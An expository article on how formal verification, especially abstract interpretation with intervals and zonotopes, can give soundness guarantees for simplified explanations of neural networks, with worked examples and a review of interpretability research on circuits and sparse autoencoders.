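# Formal soundness guarantees for simplified explanations of neural networks

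## What makes a simplified explanation of a network sound rather than plausible?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through many small arithmetic steps. The constants in those steps come from training on data, not from a programmer. Anyone with a copy of the network can read them, but a modern network has millions or billions, and reading them one at a time explains very little. People who want to understand a network therefore study a smaller or more readable replacement, called a simplified explanation.

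A simplified explanation of a neural network can be convincing but wrong. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, has tools for ruling this out. Many of these tools come from abstract interpretation, a theory of sound approximation that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing ordinary software.

### Networks and what people replace them with

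A network is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a matrix of weights A, a list of biases b and an activation function f, which together turn an input x into f(Ax + b). Each row of A holds the weights of one neuron, which multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and a bias, and applies f to the sum. The results are the layer's activations, which are the input to the next layer. A very common choice of f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

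Bollig's first example is a network with three neurons, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂). The output is the first plus the second minus the third. The second minus the third is x₂, so the output is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is the larger of the two inputs. "It returns the larger input" is therefore a simplified but exactly correct explanation of this network.

A second network in the same notes has the same shape but different weights. The explanation "it returns roughly the larger input" looks good on three pairs of positive inputs but fails on a negative pair. The network returns 3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, but it returns 0.07 for −3 and −2, where the larger input is −2.

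One of the four main kinds of simplified explanation is a reduced network, which has the same sort of parts as the original but fewer of them. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) presents a way to build one so that any set of input features that determines the reduced network's answer provably determines the original's too.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation, made up of the neurons or larger components that supposedly produce some behaviour. To run a circuit alone, researchers must replace the activations outside it, a step they call patching. The usual replacements are zeros, averages, or values sampled from other inputs (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*).

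Replacement networks are the main tool for interpreting large language models, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers train a second, wider network to imitate one part of the model with only a few of its own units active at a time. They then interpret those units, called features. A sparse autoencoder reproduces a layer's activations from those same activations, while a transcoder reproduces the output of one block of the model from that block's input. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), most published interpretations of language models describe a replacement network rather than the model itself.

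The fourth kind is an algorithm, a short program that a person can follow and whose steps correspond to the network's. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) worked one out in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* for a small network that decides whether a logical formula can be made true. Their program first sorts the formula into clauses and then tries assignments of true and false to its variables.

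### Plausible, faithful, sound

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that much previous work had conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if it matches how the model arrives at its output. Either can occur without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will give fluent reasons for each decision, but nothing ties those reasons to the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worried that a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, might mistake that explanation for the model's actual grounds.

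Human ratings cannot show whether an explanation is sound. A reader who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so ratings measure only plausibility. Usefulness is no better a test. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the correct answers, even though none of the highlights would show which words influenced the model's output.

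Faithfulness needs a measure other than human approval, but there is no agreement on which, so an explanation can be called faithful only by a particular measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the current measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point to two research groups that analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed mutually inconsistent mechanisms, both of which appeared valid.

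A sound explanation makes a claim about the network and includes a proof that the claim holds for every input in a stated region. The term comes from program analysis. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) defines it using sets. If f(X) is the set of all outputs that a network produces from inputs in X, and F(X) is the set of outputs that an analysis method predicts, then the method is sound if f(X) ⊆ F(X) for every X it can handle. The predicted set must therefore contain every output the network produces from X, though it may also contain outputs that never occur.

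A set like F(X) is an over-approximation, and the less it adds to the true set, the more precise it is. (Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "precision" differently, for how sharply an explanation's predictions concentrate.) Over-approximations are useful because a larger set is often much easier to compute, and if every output in it has some property, then so does every real output. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding the input features that determine a network's decision, relies on this inference. If some output in the larger set lacks the property, every real output may still have it, because the output that lacks it may be one of the additions.

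For a simplified explanation S of a network N, the most common claim has this form:

for every x in Z, |N(x) − S(x)| ≤ δ.

Z is the region and δ is the tolerance, the largest difference allowed. Hadad and colleagues require this of circuits, with Z made of small balls around chosen inputs and the patched values fixed in advance. Ladner and Althoff require it of replacement networks, measure the difference in the coordinate where it is largest, and call the property δ-equivalence. In both cases soundness is a relation between a claim, a network and a region, so "this circuit is sound" is incomplete unless the claim and region are specified. Changing the region, tolerance or patched values changes the claim, and the old proof may no longer apply.

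The original network is the easiest of these to leave out of a guarantee. Ladner and Althoff imagine a replacement network with biases so large that the same harmless-looking features are active for every input. One could correctly prove that rephrasing a sentence never changes the replacement's active features, but the proof would be useless because the original network might be doing anything.

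The hard part of verifying a network is normally stating the claim exactly. Bollig remarks that it is extremely hard to define when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. Simplified explanations mostly avoid this problem because they are compared with the original network, which is already a formula.

A simplified explanation can leave out information about a network and still match its output on every input. For example, "it returns the larger input" leaves out everything about the three neurons but always gives the right output. Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that strict faithfulness was attainable, because an explanation is an approximation and so must lose information and deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. Their argument doesn't show that the outputs must differ. Where they do differ, a sound claim can allow for the difference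 in δ or exclude those inputs from Z. Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal to grade faithfulness by neighbourhoods of the input space is close to the second option.

An explanation can match a network's output on every input and still misdescribe how the network computes it. For example, the larger of two numbers is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and it is also x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both formulas agree with Bollig's first network on every input, but only one describes what its neurons do. A claim about the mechanism therefore has to include intermediate values. Palumbo and colleagues include them by comparing the program with the network at each step as well as at the end.

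### A network with two neurons

The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has one input, two neurons and one output. When x is positive, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs zero. When x is negative, the first outputs zero and the second outputs −x. The network therefore computes |x|.

The circuit consisting of the first neuron alone, with zero patched in for the second, computes ReLU(x). It agrees exactly with the network on any test set of positive numbers, however large. The difference between them is the missing term, ReLU(−x), which is 0 for positive x and grows to 1 as x falls from 0 to −1. The claim "the network computes ReLU(x)" is therefore false on the region [−1, 1], where the error reaches 1.

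The claim can be made sound by weakening it or by shrinking the region it covers. For every x in [−1, 1], the missing term lies between 0 and 1, so the weaker claim "the network computes ReLU(x), plus an error between 0 and 1" is sound on that region. On [0.2, 1], −x is always negative, so the missing term is always zero and the original claim holds with δ = 0.

The error also depends on the patched value. If inputs are spread evenly over [−1, 1], the second neuron's average activation is 0.25. Patching in that average instead of zero turns the circuit into ReLU(x) + 0.25. Its worst error falls from 1 to 0.75, but it is now wrong by 0.25 on every positive input. Patching in 0.5 gives the smallest possible δ, even though 0.5 is twice the neuron's average activation.

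### The ladder of guarantees

A simplification can agree with its network in four senses, each stronger than the last. The last column of the table shows how each applies to the circuit ReLU(x) when no error is allowed.

| Guarantee | What it establishes | The circuit ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|
| One input | Equal outputs at a single x | Holds at x = 0.7 |
| A test sample | Equal outputs on a finite list | Holds on any list of positive numbers |
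| A distribution, with stated confidence | A bound on the error rate for fresh inputs from the same source | Depends on how often the source produces negative numbers |
| Every input in a region | A proof with no exceptions | Holds on [0.2, 1], fails on [−1, 1] |

Most evaluation of replacement networks stops at the second rung. Ladner and Althoff note that researchers usually report the average reconstruction error on ordinary text. Palumbo and colleagues work on the third rung. They regard equality on every input as too strong a demand in practice, so they ask that the program and network agree with high probability on inputs from a fixed distribution. They obtain a statistical certificate by counting disagreements on a test set and applying the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to turn such a count into a confidence interval for the underlying rate.

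If the true error rate is ε, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this chance falls to 0.05 when ε ≈ 0.003, so a thousand trials without an error certify with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most 0.3 per cent. If one input in 10,000 is negative, a sample of 1,000 will contain no negative numbers about nine times in ten, and the circuit ReLU(x) will then be certified. The certificate will be correct, since the real error rate is 0.01 per cent, yet the circuit is wrong on every negative input. Those errors may be tolerable to someone who cares about average behaviour, but the certificate gives no protection against someone who can choose the input.

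Only the fourth rung gives that protection, and only inside its region. When the number of possible inputs is finite, testing every input can reach that rung. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small networks that read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. A computer can run such a network on all of the about 16.8 million possible sequences. An interval such as [−1, 1] contains infinitely many points, so testing them one by one can't cover them all, and the guarantee needs an argument that applies to every point at once.

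These guarantees do not form a strict ranking, because the strongest kind, a proof, usually covers fewer inputs. A proof that covers only tiny changes to one photograph does not establish what happens on the next photograph. A statistical certificate can cover both photographs, but its guarantee is weaker. Which is more useful depends on the application.

### Convincing and false, or true and empty

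An explanation can be convincing but false. "The network passes positive numbers through and ignores the rest" is easy to remember and fits all the positive test data, but is wrong for negative numbers. Such failures are common. Hadad and colleagues took circuits that had passed a check on sampled inputs and checked them across the regions around those inputs. Between 9.5 and 46.5 per cent passed, depending on the dataset.

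A simplified explanation can also fail by being true but uninformative. "The output is some number" is sound for the two-neuron network on every region, but it is also sound for every other network with a single output, so it explains none of them. A bound that is true but too loose to be useful is called vacuous. Requiring a proof does not prevent this, because raising δ far enough can make a false claim provable.

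A bound can become loose without anyone intending it. On [−1, 1] each of the two neurons outputs something between 0 and 1. Adding these ranges gives an output between 0 and 2, which is sound, but the true range is 0 to 1 because the two neurons never reach their maximums together. In a network with many layers, this slack can build up until the bound is useless. For networks that are right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, one of the proof strategies that Gross and colleagues tried guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003 per cent, which is worse than guessing at random among 64 numbers.

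A sound explanation can also be empty over only part of its region, as the repaired claim about the circuit is. For x between −1 and 0, "ReLU(x) plus an error between 0 and 1" just means "something between 0 and 1", which one could have said without finding a circuit. For positive x the claim is more informative, because it guarantees that the output is at least x. A sensible reader of a sound explanation first compares δ with how much the network's output varies over the region.

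### The theorem and the label

Even a tight theorem covers only the mathematical object, not the labels people usually attach to it, such as "this neuron detects positive numbers" or "that feature represents disease". For replacement networks, these labels usually come from another language model, which, as Ladner and Althoff describe, summarises the inputs that activate a feature. A proof that a sparse autoencoder stays within δ of the model's activations concerns only the numbers, so it would remain valid if somebody shuffled all the labels.

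The same gap exists in the two-neuron network. Suppose x is a temperature in degrees Celsius and someone calls the first neuron a warmth detector. We can prove that ReLU(x) equals the output on [0.2, 1], but calling 0.2 degrees warm is an opinion, and no analysis of the weights can support or refute it.

Part of a label can sometimes be stated formally and proved. "This neuron is active exactly when x is greater than zero" is a formula, and its proof takes one line. The same goes for "returns the larger input". This works when the concept has a mathematical definition, which is why so much of the evidence in this field comes from networks that do arithmetic or logic. "Dog" and "pathogen" have no such definition, so the difficulty that Bollig raised about specifications still applies in full. Palumbo and colleagues concede that whether a program is readable to humans is subjective and hard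 to formalise.

Missing labels are a separate danger. Ladner and Althoff warn that a replacement network may be faithful but incomplete because it has too few features to represent something unsafe that the model computes. An auditor reading the list of active features would see no sign of the unsafe computation.

Most proofs treat weights and activations as real numbers, but computers round at every step, so the network in the theorem differs slightly from the software that runs. Albarghouthi cites work in which networks proved robust over the real numbers turned out not to be robust once the researchers accounted for rounding.

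## How far can a convincing explanation be from what the network does?

Researchers usually check a simplified explanation on inputs like the ones they used to build it. The explanation can match the network almost perfectly on those inputs and still differ from it on others.

### Simplifications that fail on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of nested brackets with 20 bracket types and at most ten levels of nesting. The network had to predict which type would close next, which required finding the most recent bracket that was still open. A transformer uses components called attention heads to draw information from earlier in a sequence. Each head compares a list of numbers at the current position (the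 query) with a list at each earlier position (the key), and draws information mainly from the closest matches.

The researchers simplified the second layer's attention head in three ways. Dimensionality reduction kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries varied most over 1,000 training sequences. Clustering replaced each key or query with the nearest of a small set of typical ones. One-hot attention left the keys and queries unchanged but made the head attend only to the best match.

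A four-dimensional version of the network reproduced nearly all of its predictions on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original network was still almost always right, but the four-dimensional version's predictions differed considerably from the network's. A version with one-hot attention matched the network on new patterns too, and differed from it only on sequences nested more deeply than the training data. On those, the network was right about 75 per cent of the time and the one-hot version slightly more often, so using that version to predict the network's behaviour would overestimate the network's accuracy.

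The directions that vary most seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether the current depth is odd or even. That is enough for familiar sequences, but the network relies on finer distinctions for harder ones.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in larger networks that complete computer code. The simplified and original networks, trained on Java, agreed less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but agreement did not fall on more deeply nested Java. The worst case was a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the program. Simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated words to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages.

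Later work found the same weakness in other kinds of explanation. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found with one variant of a task can match the network poorly on another, and a circuit with a high score may combine two separate mechanisms. In replacement networks, rewording a sentence can change which features are active.

Friedman and colleagues expect that building and testing simplifications on more varied data will help in some cases, for example if the clusters come from sequences that include deeper nesting. But dimensionality reduction will still tend to drop features that vary little from input to input, even when the network relies on them heavily. Held-out tests find only the failures their designers thought to look for. One-hot attention would have passed if nobody had tested it on more deeply nested brackets,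 and a proof that covered only inputs up to ten levels deep would also have missed this failure.

### High scores from untrained networks

A readable feature may have little to do with anything the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model describe them. They scored the descriptions by how well a language model could use them to tell whether marked words really activated the feature.

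In the smallest Pythia models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and for the largest model the scores overlapped. The scoring procedure could still detect a bad explanation. In a control where every word received a fresh random code each time it appeared, scores were close to chance.

The descriptions of the random networks were often accurate. For example, one feature in an untrained network was active on the word "papers", and its description identified that word. Every word enters a transformer as its own list of numbers, and random weights scramble these lists but leave them distinguishable. This is probably why an autoencoder can find a "papers" feature in an untrained network, though Heap and colleagues leave the exact cause open.

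Heap and colleagues propose a partial fix, measuring how widely a feature's activity is spread over different words. In trained models this spread grew from layer to layer, while features of random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. Spread alone isn't enough, because the meaningless features in the control were also active on many words. Features that were both widespread and well described were characteristic of the trained models. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score can't show that autoencoders learn something from trained models, not that they learn nothing.

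Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Descriptions of features scored 0.87 for these baselines and 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. But one baseline was only partly random, because training could turn its features away from their random starting directions until the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) fell to 0.8. At that limit, each feature has a component of length 0.6, perpendicular to its starting direction, that training could change. The comparison is therefore better evidence against the metrics than for the claim that random features are as good as learned ones.

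A test with artificial data avoids this ambiguity and shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without recovering most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four autoencoder designs on them. All four accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent, with the rare features missing.

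*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running every method on randomised networks as well. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scans found responses to photographs of people. In one of the paper's tests, simple classifiers used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether film reviews were positive. The classifiers beat guessing at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish their results at any layer from those for 100 randomised copies of BERT. Other findings survive the comparison. For example, the last layers of a small Pythia model encode the locations of places better than randomised layers do. A random baseline can therefore expose an explanation that would fit almost any network of the same shape, but it doesn't help researchers choose between two incompatible explanations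 that both beat it.

### Causal tests can mislead too

A feature can be described accurately even if the network doesn't use it. To show that the network uses a feature, researchers intervene on it and measure the effect on the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore places claims based on interventions near the top of a scale that begins with presence in the activations.

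Interventions solve part of the problem, but the result depends on the patched value. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. The effect also appeared on rephrased and new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons were part of the mechanism for recalling capitals.

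But when Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, the answer barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, typically varying by about 0.12 around a value of 2.5. The model needed that constant contribution, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about Paris or any other particular city. Patching from similar inputs exposes this kind of mistake, which a comparison with random neurons misses. Patching can still mislead, because values from another question can disrupt a computation for reasons unrelated to the concept under study. Researchers also disagree about whether intervening on directions that span many neurons can activate pathways that are normally dormant.

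### Different features from the same data

If an autoencoder found the features a network uses, training it again should give roughly the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on one layer of a Pythia model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They paired features across the two autoencoders to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that write it back.

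Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 per cent. Extra training runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in each still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865.

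The result undermines the use of one autoencoder as an inventory of features, since a feature may be missing because of the random seed. It doesn't make the individual descriptions false, because these features may all reflect real patterns in the activations.

Design choices affect the instability. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. An older type of autoencoder, which uses ReLU, was more stable than the newer type used in the main experiments. A cautious researcher could keep only the features that recur across seeds. This would remove some accidents of initialisation but also discard many interpretable features, and recurrence still wouldn't show that the network uses the features that remain.

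### Many explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's tests single out one explanation, a property they call identifiability. They chose networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

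They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits made no errors. Next they tried to interpret each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, about 536 different interpretations fitted each circuit. Some of the 85 circuits differ only trivially, because a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as another circuit.

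Their second search is harder to dismiss. Many algorithms compute XOR. For example, "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first" involve different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold each one's intermediate values. To test a choice of neurons, they copied those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, made the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to place their intermediate values in the network.

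The problem got worse as networks grew. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the benefit levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

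*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. The input X is 0 or 1, neurons A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The circuit containing only A, with zero patched in for B, always returns X, as the full network does. The same is true of the circuit containing only B, with zero patched in for A. Checking both values of X proves that each circuit matches the network on every input with δ = 0, so both explanations are sound even though they share no neurons.

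Preferring the smaller circuit can't decide between the circuit containing only A and the one containing only B, because they are the same size. Any other preference that treats A and B alike also fails, since swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Interventions, however, rule out both circuits. If we force A to be 1 while X is 0, the network returns 1, but the circuit containing only B still predicts 0. Forcing B to be 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A, so only the circuit with both neurons remains. Testing more interventions can never make a failed explanation pass. In a large network, though, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidates, and both XOR algorithms passed a demanding set.

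Language models have the same ambiguity. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied GPT-2 on a task where the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. After finding one circuit, they searched for another, penalising reuse of the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared only 96, and both got every test sentence right. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the model, the remainder scored 46 per cent, no better than guessing. This drop doesn't show that the first circuit is indispensable, because the second does the task with few of the same connections.

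Chen and colleagues conclude that the model performs the task through several distinct, partly redundant mechanisms that share few connections. Their results support non-uniqueness more strongly than they support this explanation for it, because the search selects connections that can do the task when everything else is set to zero. The full model may not use those connections in the same way.

Yavuz found alternatives inside much smaller groups by testing all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. The questions needed two steps of reasoning, and patching the neurons made the models prefer the intermediate answer to the final one. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching all 12 neurons had this effect, patching either of two non-overlapping subsets also had it.

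It is still unclear how much such rival explanations really differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable, which suggests that some rivals are versions of one explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

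### When more than one explanation is sound

Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. For choosing between explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend those that are simple, hard to adjust after the fact, and successful on data not used to construct them. These criteria help when explanations differ in complexity or make different predictions, but they can't separate the two one-neuron circuits above on any ordinary input.

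Whether this matters for a sound explanation depends on how people use the explanation. If two explanations are each within δ of the network throughout a region, they are within 2δ of each other there, so they predict nearly the same outputs. But people may draw very different conclusions from them about which parts of the network to change. Someone could prove that neuron A alone reproduces the example network, delete A to stop the behaviour, and find the output unchanged because B still copies the input.

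## How does abstract interpretation guarantee that nothing is left out?

Abstract interpretation runs a network once on a description of a whole region of inputs, such as "x is between −1 and 1". Each layer turns one description into another. The last description covers every output the network can produce from that region, usually along with some it can't. Testing runs the network on one input at a time, so it misses any input nobody thinks to try, such as brackets nested more deeply than usual.

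Cousot and Cousot (1977) developed the theory in *Abstract interpretation* for ordinary programs, which have loops and branches. The theory uses sets of concrete values, a family of descriptions, two maps between them, and a version of each program operation that works on descriptions.

### Sets, descriptions and the maps between them

A property of numbers can be treated as the set of numbers that have it, so "positive" is the set of all positive numbers. If X ⊆ Y, every number with property X also has property Y, which makes X at least as strong a property as Y.

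A computer can't store most sets of real numbers, because they are infinite and can have any shape. An abstract domain is a family of descriptions that a computer can store. In the interval domain, each description is a pair of numbers [l, u]. The symbol ⊑ orders descriptions by precision. For example, [0, 1] ⊑ [−1, 2] because [0, 1] lies inside [−1, 2].

The concretization function γ turns a description into the set of all values that fit it. For example, γ([0.1, 0.9]) is the set of all real numbers from 0.1 to 0.9. The abstraction function α turns a set into a description; for example, α({0.1, 0.4, 0.9}) = [0.1, 0.9]. Applying α and then γ to this set adds values such as 0.5 but loses none.

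The two maps form a Galois connection if, for every set X and every description a,

α(X) ⊑ a if and only if X ⊆ γ(a).

For intervals, the left side means that the smallest and largest members of X lie within a, and the right side means that every member does, so the two are equivalent.

When a is α(X), the left side of the condition is true, so X ⊆ γ(α(X)), which means that abstraction never loses a value. When a is any description that covers X, the condition gives α(X) ⊑ a, so no such description is more precise than α(X). A Galois connection therefore guarantees that every set has a best description, as Cousot and Cousot (2014) explain in *Abstract Interpretation*, an overview of the field.

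### Why soundness carries from layer to layer

For each operation f in the network, the analysis needs an abstract operation f♯ that works on descriptions. It is sound if, for every description a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)).

For any value that fits a, applying f must give a result that fits f♯(a). With a Galois connection, the most precise sound f♯ applies γ, then f, then α.

In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) list the interval rules for PyRAT, their verifier (a program that tries to prove that a network has a property on a whole region). The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d]. Multiplying by a negative number swaps the ends, so −[a, b] = [−b, −a]. ReLU never decreases, so it turns [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

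Even simple rules can be wrong. Cousot and Cousot mention an early analysis of signs that was unsound because it relied on the schoolbook rule that a negative times a positive is negative. The rule fails at zero, since −1 × 0 = 0.

Suppose now that a network has two layers, f₁ and f₂, and that a₀ describes a region containing the inputs X. Let a₁ = f₁♯(a₀) and a₂ = f₂♯(a₁). Then:

1. X ⊆ γ(a₀), because the starting description covers the inputs.
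2. f₁(X) ⊆ f₁(γ(a₀)) ⊆ γ(a₁), because f₁♯ is sound.
3. f₂(f₁(X)) ⊆ f₂(γ(a₁)) ⊆ γ(a₂), because f₂♯ is sound.

The same step works for any further layer, whatever its weights, so someone who proves the rules for addition, multiplication by a constant and ReLU sound has proved the analysis sound for every network built from those operations. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, call this soundness by construction. They add that people usually write the soundness proofs by hand and may make mistakes, and that the software may contain bugs.

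Composing the rules preserves soundness but not precision. The final description can be much too wide even if every rule is the best possible for its own operation.

### Intervals and zonotopes on the two-neuron network

For inputs in [−1, 1], the network from the first section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has outputs in [0, 1], but adding its neurons' intervals gives [0, 2]. Intervals lose precision because they describe each neuron separately, without recording that both depend on the same x. Lemesle and colleagues give a simpler example, in which x − x on [−1, 1] comes out as [−2, 2] instead of zero.

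Zonotopes keep track of such connections. *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* (Goubault and Putot, 2009) describes each quantity as a constant plus multiples of noise symbols ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each ranging from −1 to 1. Quantities that depend on the same source of uncertainty share a symbol. The points that a list of these expressions can reach form a zonotope, a flat-sided shape symmetric about its centre.

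On [−1, 1] we can write x = ε₁ and −x = −ε₁, so x − x is exactly zero. Zonotopes handle additions and multiplications by constants without any loss, but ReLU has a kink at zero and needs an approximation. PyRAT uses one from DeepZ, a system that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, introduced. If the input z to a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

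az ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ az + b, where a = u/(u − l) and b = −ul/(u − l).

The two bounds are parallel lines, and a new noise symbol covers the gap between them. With l = −1 and u = 1, both a and b are 1/2. This gives

ReLU(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + ε₂/4 and ReLU(−x) = −x/2 + 1/4 + ε₃/4.

These expressions are safe because ReLU(x) − x/2 equals |x|/2, which stays between 0 and 1/2 on this region. When we add them, x/2 and −x/2 cancel, leaving 1/2 + ε₂/4 + ε₃/4. This gives a bound of 0 to 1, which is the exact range.

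The zonotope descriptions of the individual neurons are looser than the intervals. The expression for ReLU(x) can be anywhere from −1/2 to 1, though ReLU is never negative. The gain comes entirely from the x that the expressions share, which can cancel when they are combined. When it doesn't cancel, zonotopes can give looser bounds than intervals, as in the second row of this table.

| Function and region | Intervals | Zonotopes | True range |
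|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−1, 1] |
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 2] | [0, 3] | [−1/3, 2] | [0, 2] |

The third row shows that the answer on [−1, 1] was exact partly because the region is symmetric. But both bounds in that row are sound, so every true output lies in their overlap, [0, 2], which is the exact range. This is why PyRAT always runs an interval analysis alongside its other domains and combines the results.

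The same arithmetic can check a simplified explanation. The circuit S(x) = ReLU(x) differs from the network N by at most 1 on [−1, 1]. If we bound N and S separately with intervals, we get [0, 2] and [0, 1], so the difference lies in [−1, 2] and the best tolerance we can prove is δ = 2. With zonotopes, we can subtract the expressions before computing any range. The symbol ε₂ cancels because N and S contain the same neuron, which leaves −x/2 + 1/4 + ε₃/4. This lies between −1/2 and 1, so we can prove δ = 1, which is the true worst error.

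How a function is written also affects its bound. Bollig's first network computes the larger of a and b as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), and Lemesle and colleagues replace that formula with ReLU(a − b) + b before analysing a network. The two formulas are always equal, but the shorter one has one ReLU to approximate instead of three. If a and b each lie in [−1, 1], zonotopes give [−1.5, 2.5] for the long formula and [−1, 2] for the short one, while the true range is [−1, 1]. In this small case, simplifying the network exactly makes it easier to verify.

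### Domains with no best description

Some useful domains have no Galois connection, because some sets have no best description in them. Cousot and Cousot give the example of describing a disk with polyhedra, which in two dimensions are polygons. Any polygon that contains the disk has a corner outside it, and trimming that corner slightly gives a smaller polygon that still contains the disk. There is therefore no smallest polygon containing the disk, so α is undefined for it.

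Zonotopes have a similar problem. According to *Quadratic Zonotopes* (2014), two zonotopes do not always have a least upper bound, which would be the most precise zonotope that covers both. Goubault and Putot's version has minimal upper bounds, which cannot be made smaller and still cover both zonotopes, but there may be several, with none more precise than all the others.

The soundness argument still holds because its three steps never used α. They require only abstract operations that are sound with respect to γ and a starting description that covers the inputs. Zonotopes have both. If the region is a box, with a range [l, u] for each input, the expression (l + u)/2 + ε(u − l)/2, with a separate symbol ε for each input, describes it exactly. For any other region, one can first put a box around it, which loses some precision.

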